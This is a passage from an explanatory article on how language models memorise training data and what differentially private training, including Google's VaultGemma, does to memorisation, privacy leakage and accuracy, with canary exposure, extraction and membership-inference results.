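But the models also became better at reasoning. Training on puzzles with a given number of characters generally improved accuracy on puzzles with more or fewer characters. After training on 10,000 eight-character puzzles with answers but no worked solutions, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of unseen ones, up from almost none. Llama3-8B improved even when every training answer was wrong about at least one character, so memorising complete answers cannot explain its improvement. GPT-4o-mini did not improve when all its training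 answers were wrong.

As training continued, LiMem rose on the training puzzles, but the model failed a smaller share of its solved puzzles after they were changed. Suppose a model at first solves 40% of the training puzzles but solves only 8% both before and after a change. Its LiMem is 0.32. Later it solves all of them, and 50% in both versions, so its LiMem is 0.50. More memorisation can therefore accompany both a larger drop after a change (50 points rather than 32) and much better performance on the changed puzzles.

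### Secret numbers and the case for private training

Research on private language models began with a different concern, that they might reveal personal information. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a model on the result. The model had only about 600,000 parameters, too few to store the whole dataset, but it completed the number when given the beginning of the sentence and the first few digits.

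To measure this kind of memorisation, the team inserted random "canary" sequences and ranked each one against all the alternatives that they could have inserted instead:

exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the inserted one)

The highest possible exposure for a random nine-digit number is about 30. In one test, the inserted number ranked first, and the model assigned it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up.

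The memorisation began early in training, well before performance on new text stopped improving. Early stopping and dropout did not prevent it. Only differentially private training eliminated it, but it reduced accuracy somewhat. Two other models in the study had almost the same accuracy but memorised a canary to very different degrees. Such a pair would be ideal for testing whether memorisation affects robustness, but the study was about privacy and did not test that.

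Differential privacy protects a unique secret much better than it limits the memorisation score. At ε = 2, training on one example can multiply the chance of any output by at most about 7.4, apart from the small allowance δ. If a model would have a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a random number without training on it, that chance stays below one in 100 million when the model trains on the number once. If a classifier would label a photograph correctly 35% of the time without training on it, that chance could rise to 91% under the same guarantee.

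### VaultGemma

Google trained VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model, with DP-SGD from the start. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), ε is at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Each batch held about 518,000 sequences, which kept the noise in the average gradient small. The noise vector's length was about 4% of the clipping threshold, compared with 63% for the far smaller logistic regressions on hospital records.

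To test for memorisation, Google took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it produced the next 50. Google found no exact matches and none within 10% of the original. All the non-private Gemma models reproduced some text. In the model card, Google calls the result strong validation of DP-SGD.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested 14,460 passages that a model is more likely to have memorised, each appearing at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% exactly, compared with 10.9% for the non-private Gemma 2 2B. The team had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they could not check how often each passage appeared in it.

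The guarantee covers each sequence separately, so this does not contradict it. If a nine-digit secret appears in 11 sequences, ε for all of them together is 22, and the guarantee no longer rules out recall. Google's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and different documents can also share text. In a blog post on VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one sequence but can generally learn one that appears in many.

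The table compares VaultGemma's accuracy, in per cent, with that of two non-private models.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a text continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy, school science | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| PIQA, everyday physics | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |

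VaultGemma performs roughly as well as GPT-2, a model from 2019. It trails Gemma 3 most on TriviaQA, where many answers depend on facts that may be rare in the training data. Private training may not explain the whole gap, because Gemma 3 also uses a newer training recipe.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, made a closer comparison between VaultGemma and Gemma 2 2B, which has the same training mixture but twice as many parameters. They asked both models to write encyclopaedia articles about scientific topics and used another model to check the claims. They found that 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% of Gemma 2's.

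The team also trained GPT-2 on invented facts. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of them, even those it saw 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. But the training set contained only about 580 statements, so the noise was probably far more disruptive than it was with VaultGemma's enormous batches.

Google tested VaultGemma only on standard benchmarks, not on rewritten or replaced questions, so its results are not evidence about robustness to distribution shift. Some of these benchmarks would also be poor starting points for such a test. VaultGemma scored about 62% on BoolQ, the same as always answering "yes" would. It scored 26.5% on ARC-Challenge, a science test with mostly four-option questions, where guessing would score about 25%. Rewriting those questions could hardly lower its accuracy, however much it had memorised.

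### Fine-tuning on 300 patient sentences

One small experiment seems to show that private training improves performance on text unlike the training data. *LLM-CEG* (Mivule, 2026) fine-tuned DistilGPT-2, an 82-million-parameter model, on 300 artificial sentences about patients' diagnoses and medications. It then measured perplexity, where lower is better, on 50 general sentences with no medical content.

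| Fine-tuning | Final training loss | Perplexity on general text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.15 | 179.9 |
| Private, ε = 8 | 1.04 | 119.6 |
| Private, ε = 2 | 2.79 | 121.3 |
| Private, ε = 0.5 | 6.08 | 122.0 |

The ordinary model also leaked much more about its training data. A membership inference attack was right 85.8% of the time on the ordinary model and about 60% of the time on the private models. The attack on the private models was no better than always guessing "member", since 300 of the 500 test sentences came from the training data.

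Ten passes through 300 nearly identical sentences probably made the ordinary model forget some of the general English that DistilGPT-2 had learned in pretraining, while clipping and noise kept the private models closer to the pretrained model. The model with ε = 0.5 had learned much less about the patient sentences than the one with ε = 8, yet their perplexities on general text were almost the same. This would make sense if neither model's ability on such text had changed much since pretraining. Mivule suggests instead that privacy noise acted as a regulariser and improved generalisation.

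The comparison omits DistilGPT-2's perplexity on the same 50 sentences before fine-tuning. If that perplexity was about 120, private training preserved the model's existing performance on general English. If it was 60, both methods caused forgetting, but private training caused less. Private fine-tuning improved the model's general English only if the original perplexity was well above 120.

Ramesh and colleagues' experiments show why this baseline matters. They fine-tuned a larger model, GPT-J, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including new ones about AI, and then had it write about those AI topics. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of the model's claims were correct. This rose to 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning but was 31.6% after private fine-tuning at ε = 8, so private fine-tuning added no measurable knowledge of these topics.

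They also found no significant difference between private and ordinary fine-tuning in how well GPT-J retained facts from pretraining. The forgetting in Mivule's experiment may therefore depend on its small, repetitive dataset. On science articles, the private models often had lower perplexity than the ordinary one but made fewer correct claims.

A second useful baseline would be an ordinary model that stopped training earlier. In Mivule's experiment, ordinary fine-tuning averaged a training loss of 1.00 in its first pass, already slightly below the final loss of the private model with ε = 8. If an ordinary model that stopped after that pass also had a perplexity of about 120, less training would explain the result just as well as privacy does.

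Even with both baselines, testing the fine-tuned models on general English would measure forgetting rather than robustness. To test robustness, a researcher could take private and ordinary models that predict the original kind of record equally well and compare them on patient records from another hospital, with different phrasing and a different mix of diagnoses.
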